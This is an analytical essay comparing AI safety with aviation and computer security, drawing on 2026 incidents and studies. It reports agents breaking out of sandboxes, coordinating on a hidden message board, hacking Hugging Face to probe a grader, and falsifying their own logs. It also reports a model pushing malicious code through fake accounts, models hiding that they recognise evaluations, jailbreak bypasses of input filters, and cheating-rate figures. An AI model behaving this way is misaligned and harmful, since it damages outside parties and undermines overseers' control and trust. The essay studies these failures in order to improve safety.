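Developers have still made attacks harder. In early 2025 Anthropic added separate models that screen its chatbot's inputs and outputs, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Volunteers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding one method that worked on every forbidden question. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public, somebody found such a method within a week.

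Blocking all but 4.4 per cent of attempts would be quite good if the failures were random. But someone who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a customer who keeps trying, so the actual chance may be lower. The screens protect much less well against someone who finds a reliable method and shares it.

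Carlsmith's practical standard of alignment requires a model to behave well only on inputs it will actually receive. If millions of people can use a model and some of them are hostile, those inputs will include the worst ones anyone finds. The practical standard then moves closer to the much harder one of behaving well on every possible input.

Williams-King and colleagues want developers to follow Rust's example and build models with guarantees from the start. In one version, a powerful AI would have to supply a mathematical proof that an action is harmless, and a simple program would check the proof before the AI could act. A valid proof stays valid however intelligent the AI is. But developers would need a mathematical definition of harmlessness. A compiler can look for memory errors because they have an exact definition, whereas harmlessness depends on things like human intentions, which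 nobody knows how to define mathematically.

### Does alignment need a security mindset?

The security expert Bruce Schneier says that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a "security mindset" think about how to make them fail. Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers need this mindset. Unlike a bridge designer, a cipher designer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. Cryptographers give little weight to a designer's confidence in their own cipher, because anyone can invent one that they can't break themselves.

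The mindset also makes people take small oddities seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, treat any crash as a possible security hole, even if nobody knows how to exploit it. An alignment researcher with the same attitude would treat even minor strange behaviour as a sign that the training method might be wrong, and would not be satisfied with training away that one behaviour.

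This argument applies even if an AI has no hostility toward its makers, because a search for high scores can find flaws as a hostile person would. Suppose an automatic grader gives full marks to a wrong answer in one case out of a million. Someone who checks the grader on 1,000 random answers has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing such a mistake. A training process that tries ten million answers and reinforces whatever scores well is almost certain to encounter one, and will then teach the model to repeat the wrong answer. Reward hacking can arise in this way.

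Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison with computer security in 2023. He argued that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is strange enough that intuitions from other fields mislead. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption procedure would probably ruin it. They can also add together the changes made by training a model on each of two tasks, and often get a model that is good at both. Pope also pointed out that the mathematics of training is not an opponent. He agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent, and that a security mindset would be appropriate if somebody had built one.

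Pope's examples show that machine learning tolerates a lot of error, but nobody chose the changes in those examples to do harm. Image classifiers also tolerate random noise, yet they fail when someone chooses the noise to fool them. A model can therefore be robust enough for ordinary engineering and still be vulnerable to attack.

His examples also concern a model's abilities more than its aims. One critic replied that a rocket will miss the Moon if somebody doubles one of its steering values, however well its engines run. There is some evidence for this distinction in AI. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless examples could unintentionally weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, and that the ability to do the task survived better than the safety training.

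The security comparison also has weaknesses. Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed it while thinking about formal agents that maximise a number, and such an agent would exploit any error in the number. Language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they usually understand what a vague instruction means. Developers then train them to be helpful using human ratings that are full of mistakes. If every small mistake in training produced a disastrous aim, today's chatbots should behave far worse than they do. Pope is right that this is progress on a problem many people expected to be much harder.

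How long that progress lasts depends partly on how hard the training process searches for high scores. A model that mostly imitates people is unlikely to find a flaw in a grader, but one that practises a task millions of times for a score has many chances to find one. Stronger training could therefore make the comparison with computer security more accurate over time, even if it was a poor guide to the chatbots of 2023.

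Both sides could accept a security mindset for some parts of the work. Training or hostile users will search graders, monitors and filters for weaknesses, so developers should expect any defence that isn't very thorough to fail. The comparison with computer security is much weaker evidence that training will produce an AI with hostile aims. An encryption scheme has attackers from the day someone publishes it, but whether an AI becomes an attacker depends on how its developers train it.

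Dickens points to the long period of attack in cryptography. The same approach would suit AI monitors if the attackers had the strongest AI available and repeated the exercise for each new generation of models.

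## Whether AI failures teach what plane crashes taught

By late 2026, AI companies had serious failures of their own to investigate, so there is now evidence about whether such failures teach anything. Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to long service, thorough investigation and small design changes. Learning from AI failures also requires that the systems not hide their faults, a condition aircraft meet by nature because a cracked engine part does nothing to hide the crack.

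### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It left off many of the safeguards in its public products to measure what its models could do.

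Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents later discussed with each other. One stuck agent left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Others found it and began using the store as a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated for METR and Redwood Research, count about 1,200 agents on the board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

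By then the agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of a break-in. But they had read a published description of the test and expected a grader to also check how they had obtained the code, so they hacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the hack was unnecessary.

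This was a far more organised case than usual of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. One agent gave assignments to hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and one called it "clearly unethical".

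### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates come from its own account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
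| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store, and security staff step in |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board in the repaired store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May. They treated the crash as an ordinary security fault, closed the hole they knew about and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board. The agents soon had another board. Agents may look for a way around a fix, a problem engineers don't face when they replace a cracked part on a plane.

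OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. In one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and they sometimes received high scores for answers they got that way. OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

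The company now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also isolated its test environments more strictly and is rewarding models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

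LeCun blamed the sandboxes, which did leak. OpenAI's changes address both the leaks and the training that rewarded agents for looking for them. In this respect, OpenAI responded as a good airline does after a crash. It was also lucky that the first large failure of this kind did limited damage.

### Plenty of use, little stability

AI systems build up experience much faster than aircraft. After the attack, Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records of its Claude models' activity, including tests and training runs, for similar behaviour, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). ICAO's accident figures imply about 36 million scheduled flights in 2025, a rate at which airlines would need about 13 years to make 481 million flights.

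A model can therefore build up a large record even if its maker replaces it after ten weeks. Suppose it does a million tasks a day and all 70 million go well. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below about four in 100 million. Boeing's 737-600 to -900 jets have made only about twice as many flights since the late 1990s as the model did tasks in ten weeks.

But the rule assumes that somebody would notice every failure and that future tasks will resemble past ones. A chatbot's record of answering 70 million questions safely is very little evidence of how it would run a company's computer network unsupervised. The same model can also behave very differently in another setting. OpenAI found that attempts to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym could become more than 100 times rarer when it gave a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.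 That is good news for ChatGPT users, but it also means that a good record in ChatGPT is little evidence of how the same model would behave in a laboratory.

AI designs are much less stable than aircraft designs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The short interval wouldn't matter if the two models were nearly the same, and they may be fairly close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful difference between the new model's published training summary and earlier ones, and called the new model moderately more capable than its predecessor. But such summaries leave out most of what an engineer would want to know.

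Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on continuity between models when it argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones, citing experience with earlier models as evidence. Regulators reason in much the same way when they judge a new airliner by its predecessors. The *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which could make the record of earlier models misleading.

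After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Companies should revise their estimates as they learn how their systems perform in use, but this revision also means that the earlier estimate was too confident for the models of a few months before.

### From the record to the cause

Investigators can rerun an AI accident, but they can only partly recreate a plane crash. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to rerun one of its own hacking tests after it went wrong in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it (AISI, 2026). These actions did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took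 unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes running the model in simulated copies of the test. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

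The investigators found a pattern and showed that it was not limited to one run or one company, but they could not identify what inside the model produced the bad arguments. A metallurgist can usually explain a crack with known physics, but an AI's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does.

Interpretability researchers try to close this gap by examining a model's internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The tracing showed that this explanation was wrong. But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they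 tried, and those prompts were far shorter than the record of an agent that works for days.

Researchers can also sometimes find hidden goals. In 2025 Sam Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. Interpretability deserves only part of the credit, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal view, says researchers can usually find planted goals if the model is aware of them, but warns that this may be easier with today's models than with future ones.

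Nobody has published an explanation of this kind for the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had joined the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes judged the attackers' actions charitably. The investigators did not catch the agents lying but say they can't rule it out.

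AI failures can also be harder to find than plane crashes, which airlines don't have to search their records to discover. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a fourth from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August while gathering records to share with METR. In the later search of 481 million records, a first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

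### Who hears about an incident

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. American pilots can now report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If they report promptly, the aviation regulator generally does not punish them for unintentional violations. OpenAI's warning in May 2026 did not even get from one part of the company to another.

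AI has no established equivalent of NASA's scheme. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it can't reveal incidents nobody has made public. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators or both, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The Decoder reports that METR has also urged companies to track incidents and let outsiders investigate their causes.

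A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Europe also has reporting rules, but they may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A rule that applies only after a product's release will miss failures in testing, where the most serious known failures have happened so far.

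Companies have still published a great deal voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks of the attack. AISI described its own failure and its response in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Other developers can learn from these reports much as airlines learn from each other's crashes.

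The setting is far from blame-free, though. In the week OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The states have good reason to investigate a company whose software broke into another company's. Aviation separates the search for causes from the question of who should pay, and American law keeps the official crash investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. Without such a separation, a company that describes its mistakes in detail also supplies evidence against itself.

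Outside investigators depend on the companies as well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's safety argument. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication, a power that an airliner's manufacturer doesn't have over a crash report.

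### A machine that can recognise the inspection

Crash investigators can generally trust the flight recorder. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7 per cent of the transcripts showed an agent falsifying the record of its own actions. These falsifications were small experiments that the investigators found easy to spot, and the agents wrote about fooling the automatic grader, never about fooling people. Even so, investigators who rely on such records must first ask whether they are genuine.

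For now, AI agents seem fairly bad at hiding their misbehavior. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case he cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours. Because a more capable agent might tamper with recording systems, he wants companies to protect them as carefully as their most sensitive security equipment.

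This advantage may be shrinking. AISI has been testing the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In AISI's simulations, when a monitor could see only a model's actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones had.

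Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, and a sensible agent might well consider the possibility. But models don't always mention such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

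The trend is not uniform. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the four models tested showed less awareness than an earlier one. It also found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people after persuading itself that they were simulated, so a model that suspects tests too readily could be more dangerous in real use than in the laboratory.

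### Better behaviour or better test-taking

The best evidence that developers are learning comes from tests in a sandbox that Anthropic deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

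Rates of cheating vary enormously between models. Gray Swan, a security company, tested AI agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates in the bottom two rows are evidently avoidable, since other models complete the same scenarios while cheating far less. OpenAI's model cheated least, only a few months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the company may have learned from the attack. But one of Google's two models cheats almost eight times as often as the other, so a developer that can build a model that seldom cheats may still offer one that usually does.

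All such figures depend on what the testers can detect. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. The rates also depend on how hard the tasks are. On the hardest tasks in METR's evaluations, 16 per cent of successful runs involved cheating.

There is also evidence that training can teach models to please whoever grades their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. A model like that would do well on a sandbox test if it thought the grader disliked break-ins, regardless of how it behaved elsewhere.

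A little algebra helps to separate the two explanations. If a model takes a share *e* of the scenarios to be tests, and breaks the rules at rate *t* in those and rate *r* in the others, then

measured rate = e × t + (1 − e) × r

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 recognised 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. A measured rate of 3.1 per cent would then mean that it broke the rules in about 78 per cent of the rest. A model with a very low score could therefore, in principle, still behave terribly in real use.

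On these assumptions, awareness alone would explain the improvement if Mythos 5 had recognised only about half of the scenarios. Anthropic's other measurements suggest a much smaller change. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a model's choice, and an AI judge scored what they found. They reported such awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A rise in awareness from 32 to 43 per cent in the sandbox would have cut a rate of 39 per cent only to about 33 per cent. Opus 5.5 also did almost exactly as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, with less awareness.

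These numbers come from different tests, and none is for Mythos 5, so the calculation is only a rough check. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but offers almost no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after AISI's incident (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

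Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this effect directly in a 2025 study by removing a model's remarks about being tested from its written reasoning. The model's rate of covert rule-breaking rose from about 13 per cent to 24 per cent. If hiding the test had the same proportional effect on Mythos 5.2, its sandbox rate would be about 6 per cent, still far below 39 per cent. The study used an older model and examined a different kind of misbehaviour, but together with the awareness figures, its results make a real improvement the more likely explanation for most of the fall.

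The improvement could still be narrow. Anthropic knew after the summer that its models were breaking out of sandboxes, and a model can learn to stay inside sandboxes without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Similarly, repairing the software store at OpenAI blocked one route but left the agents free to find another. Repeating the test with unfamiliar scenarios, and without clues that it is a test, would help show how far the improvement extends, at least in situations that are safe to test.

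## How long safety took to catch up, and how long AI leaves

In Anthropic's sandbox tests, its models' behaviour improved greatly within months. Older technologies rarely became safer that fast, even after people understood a hazard and had some idea how to remove it.

### Four hazards

The table shows one serious hazard for each of the four technologies. The delay runs from the year people understood the hazard to the year the fix was widespread.

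| Technology | Hazard | Wide use | Hazard understood | Fix widespread | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliners | Mid-air collisions | 1955 | 1956 | 1993 | 37 years |
| Nuclear power | Loss of outside and backup power | 1975 | 1975 | 1988–2000 | 13–25 years |
| Cars | Crashes without a seat belt | 1925 | 1956 | 1990 | 34 years |
| Computers | Forged files | 1995 | 1996 | After 2020 | Over 24 years |

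By about 1955, American airlines were overtaking the railways in long-distance travel. Florida International University's history *Traffic Alert/Collision Avoidance System* quotes a 1956 government report which concluded that only general use of warning devices would substantially reduce the growing threat of collisions. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Airlines began flying with a commercial warning system in 1990, and Congress required large American airliners to have one by the end of 1993, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007). The worldwide requirement came ten years later.

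In 1975, when reactors supplied about 9 per cent of American electricity, the *Reactor Safety Study* showed how important a total loss of power could be. The NRC listed this as an unresolved safety issue in 1979 and issued a rule in 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter regulation, blames the delay on the industry's objections in *Disaster by Design*. It reports that before the rule, only 11 of 78 reactors had formal programmes to keep their emergency generators reliable. *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule (NUREG-1776)* (Raughley, 2003) records that the NRC completed its own evaluation in 2000. Plant owners had made the required changes by then.

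The dates for cars mark when Americans had about 20 million vehicles, when Ford advertised optional seat belts for its 1956 models, and when about half of drivers wore seat belts.

The computer row concerns MD5, which turns a file into a short fingerprint that a computer can use to check whether anyone has altered the file. An attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint can swap a harmful one for a harmless one. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, uses MD5 as an example in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Experts knew of weaknesses in 1996, the year after the internet fully opened to business. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had used such an attack to pose as Microsoft software.

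Other reasonable dates would change the delays. The delay for cars drops to 12 years if the fix counts as widespread once the law required seat belts in new cars, and the delay for MD5 drops to 16 years if it is measured from the first practical attacks. Historians also pay more attention to long delays than short ones, so a table like this probably makes safety look slower than it usually is. For example, after the TWA crash in Virginia in December 1974, American regulators gave airlines only about a year to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

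Unlike that device, which already existed, a workable collision warning had yet to be developed when Congress considered requiring one in 1971. The Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* reports that the aviation regulator replied that the equipment was not ready. Alignment is closer to collision warnings in 1971, since researchers have partial methods but none they would trust with a superintelligence.

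In every row except cars, people understood the hazard within about a year of wide use. Most of the delay came afterwards, while they developed a fix, argued about it and installed it. AI is following a similar course. Researchers described reward hacking in 2016, more than six years before chatbots came into wide use, and some models on sale ten years later still cheat in over half of test runs.

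### Calendar time or accumulated use

If safety improves mainly as people use a technology more, AI safety could catch up quickly, because people can give a model more tasks in a few months than airlines make flights in a decade. If safety depends on investigations, standards and laws, heavy use will help much less.

The table gives some evidence against use as the main factor in how quickly safety catches up. Cars had the most use of the four technologies, yet seat belts took 34 years to spread, from 1956 to 1990, while Americans drove tens of trillions of miles. Nuclear power had the least, with only about 1,000 reactor-years in the US between 1975 and 1988, yet it got its rule on power failures in those 13 years. If use were the main factor, seat belts should have spread long before that rule was adopted. Four cases can't prove much, especially when the hazards are so different.

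Aviation's statistics are hard to interpret because flying increased as the years passed. Kuchar and Drumm report that yearly flight hours for jets more than quadrupled after 1970 while the rate of mid-air collisions fell tenfold, so the expected number of collisions per year fell by more than half. Either more flying experience or more years of safety work could explain the lower rate.

A simple formula separates the two. Let *n* be the amount of use needed to reveal a problem, *u* the amount of use per year, and *c* the years needed to understand the problem, agree on a fix and install it. The total time is

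T = n/u + c

By the early 2000s, jets were flying about 40 million hours a year, with one mid-air collision every 100 million hours. At that rate, a collision would happen about once every two and a half years. If the rest of the safety process took ten years, the total would be 12.5 years. With a thousand times as much flying, the wait for a collision would fall to less than a day, but the total would still be about ten years.

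The collision-warning system shows what work can take up those ten years. Two planes on a collision course must not both climb, so their equipment has to coordinate which one does. The system can't detect a plane without a working transponder, the radio device that answers signals from other aircraft. Designers also had to keep the system from crowding the radio frequencies that air traffic controllers use, and from giving so many false alarms that pilots would ignore it. Engineers monitored the early systems in service and revised them, which helped with some of these problems, but manufacturers, airlines and governments still had to agree on one standard.

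For AI, *c* could be much smaller. A company that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for every customer overnight, without fitting equipment to 25,000 aircraft. OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can't replace the copies of a model that people have downloaded, and the history of MD5 shows that even a software fix can take decades to reach everyone. Law has also been slower. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents came almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and it only requires companies to disclose failures.

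The formula also holds only if a fix exists. Researchers still have no lasting defence against tiny changes to images that fool classifiers, more than a decade after they discovered the problem.

### Fifty releases in ten years

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after the date of its predecessor's system card. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) dates the system cards for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to February and April 2026. Other companies keep a similar pace, and Zvi Mowshowitz's November newsletter *AI #195* (2026) lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

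If a safety problem takes ten years to fix and a company releases a model every ten weeks, the number of releases in that time is

520 weeks / 10 weeks = 52

Many of these releases are small steps, so a fairer count might include only one large advance a year. The fix would then arrive ten generations late instead of 52. The four main versions of the Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, 1984, 1998 and 2017, about 16 years apart. Boeing could take ten years to learn from one version and still use the lesson in the next. If an AI developer took ten years, the system it applied the lesson to might have little in common with the one that failed.

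The number of years left is very uncertain. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. If dangerous systems don't arrive until 2040, there are 14 years left, about as long as the shortest delay in the table.

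### Slow institutions

Barak agrees with Decker that alignment is a kind of capability. As people use AI for more important work, they should become willing to pay for safety, and more resources should produce more of it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he sees some truth in the view that safety will therefore come without special effort. But he doesn't think it will come soon enough, because markets and other institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves, and the technical work also takes time.

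Barak's example is aviation, where everyone has a strong interest in safety, yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. That is a fall of about 9 per cent a year, so four years of improvement at that rate would cut the death rate by only about 31 per cent. When he wrote this in January 2025, Barak expected AI to reach roughly human-level technical ability in two to four years. He compares AI's progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

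Barak adds that aviation had an easier target. An airline can count safe landings, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. Some of these failures, such as the gradual spread of false information, may be less obvious than a crash. But he expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, lessons from today's models would remain useful, and AI designs would be more stable than the pace of new releases suggests.

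Slow institutions can also protect people, because they delay the use of AI as well as its regulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. An AI might discover drugs very quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical work, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely because of safety.

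Barak and these three researchers agree that institutions are slow, but disagree about whether slow adoption also delays the danger. If a hospital takes ten years to trust an AI with surgery, engineers have ten years to improve it, and a failure in the meantime can't hurt the hospital's patients. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted the main model involved. Criminals also don't need a regulator's approval to use AI. Slow adoption therefore protects well against accidents in medicine or air traffic control, but much less against a system that escapes from the company developing it.

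Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on slow adoption, but they also want society to become better at withstanding AI failures and misuse, because they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, however, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research. This is reassuring about how soon AI could improve itself without people, but it also weakens the hope that AI will soon do the harder parts of alignment research.

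### Gaining time by slowing down

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had reached. No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic would extend the delay if needed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

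A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. A third pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than when pretraining starts.

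In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can still improve training methods and run smaller experiments during the delay. When pretraining begins, they may have better methods than they would have had in November.

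Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A waiting period delays progress more than a single pause does because it applies again to every model that could help build the next.

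These estimates depend on an uncertain model of AI progress, and they cover only when capabilities arrive. Six weeks spent securing a model's weights, the numbers that someone could steal to copy it, might prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But a delay of weeks or months is much shorter than the decade or more that society took to deal with each hazard in the table.

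Amodei considers stopping AI development entirely infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. His plan could gain years, but it depends on governments reaching an agreement and checking that everyone keeps it, both of which institutions have usually done slowly.

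### Gaining time with AI researchers

The other way to gain time is to have AI do more of the safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattering agreement with users. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. They reduced all ten faults, and the improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had also offered ideas, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ones after about six hours on average.

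The contest favoured the agents, since they could try about 150 methods while the people could not revise their ideas. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. If the agents' work keeps improving, it could greatly shorten the search for fixes to faults researchers can already measure.

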